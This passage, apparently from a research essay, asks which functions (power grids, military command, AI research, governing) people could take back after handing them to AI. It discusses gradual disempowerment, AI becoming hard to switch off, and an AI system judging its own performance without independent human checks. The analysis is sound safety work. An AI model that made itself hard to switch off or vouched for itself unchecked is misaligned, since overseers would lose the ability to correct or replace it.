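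AI can take over reading, writing and reasoning in many trades at once, and people would need those same abilities to relearn anything else. For now, most American firms that use AI limit it to a few parts of their business, so the older cases still fit fairly well in this respect, though they will fit less well as AI spreads.

Earlier machines also improved slowly. Automatic gearboxes took about seventy years to overtake manuals in number of gears, while AI's failure rate on written work tasks has been halving about every two and a half years. If that continued, AI would fail a sixteenth as often by the time someone who began a ten-year training today finished it. The older cases don't show how to persuade people to begin such a training, or employers to pay for it. But people presumably forget no faster than they used to, so the evidence from pilots and doctors about how skills fade is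 still useful.

The biggest difference between AI and gearboxes or cash machines is that those machines didn't judge anything, so people still chose the destination and decided whether a bank was treating its customers well. After hospitals largely gave up vaginal breech birth, researchers kept comparing how the children fared, and the guidelines changed. With AI, the same system could do the work, report on how well it was going and advise on whether to keep using it.

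The older cases are therefore a good guide to why training stops and what taking work back requires once people have decided to do it, but not to whether people would realise they needed to.

### Which functions would be hardest to recover?

Losing a power grid would do the most harm in the first week, since water pumps, hospitals and telephones all need electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists critical infrastructure, finance and medicine among the areas where dependence could make AI hard to switch off. However, everyone notices a blackout and wants it fixed, and Ukrainian crews showed in 2015 that people can restore power by hand if the switches still work. But engineers might build a grid that only AI can balance, with millions of batteries and solar panels to adjust every second. They would then have to design a simpler way of running it before a blackout, because nobody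 could invent one during it.

Military decisions could be hard to take back even if officers kept their skills. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will make combat too fast for people to follow, and that armies will then have to hand decisions over to AI. An army that alone returned to human decisions would risk losing to one that hadn't, so rivals would probably have to make the change together.

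AI research is harder to recover than a craft that stays the same, because the field keeps changing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, which would amount to a million researcher-years of work every year. People who stopped following the field for three years would have three million researcher-years of work to catch up on, and the skills they had kept might no longer apply. They would also struggle to repair or judge the AI systems that ran everything else. AI could help by explaining its results, but people would need some independent way to check the explanations.

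Governing is probably the hardest function to recover, because taking back any other function requires someone to decide on it, pay for it and see it through. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could lose the ability to govern by bypassing human deliberation because it is slow and expensive, and getting worse at it each time. People keep their votes and official positions but lose the ability to contest decisions. A parliament that had relied on AI to draft and weigh its laws for thirty years would have to take back the other functions with a weakened ability to govern. Its country could hardly rely on neighbouring countries to govern it in the meantime, the way hospitals hit by ransomware could send their patients to neighbouring hospitals.
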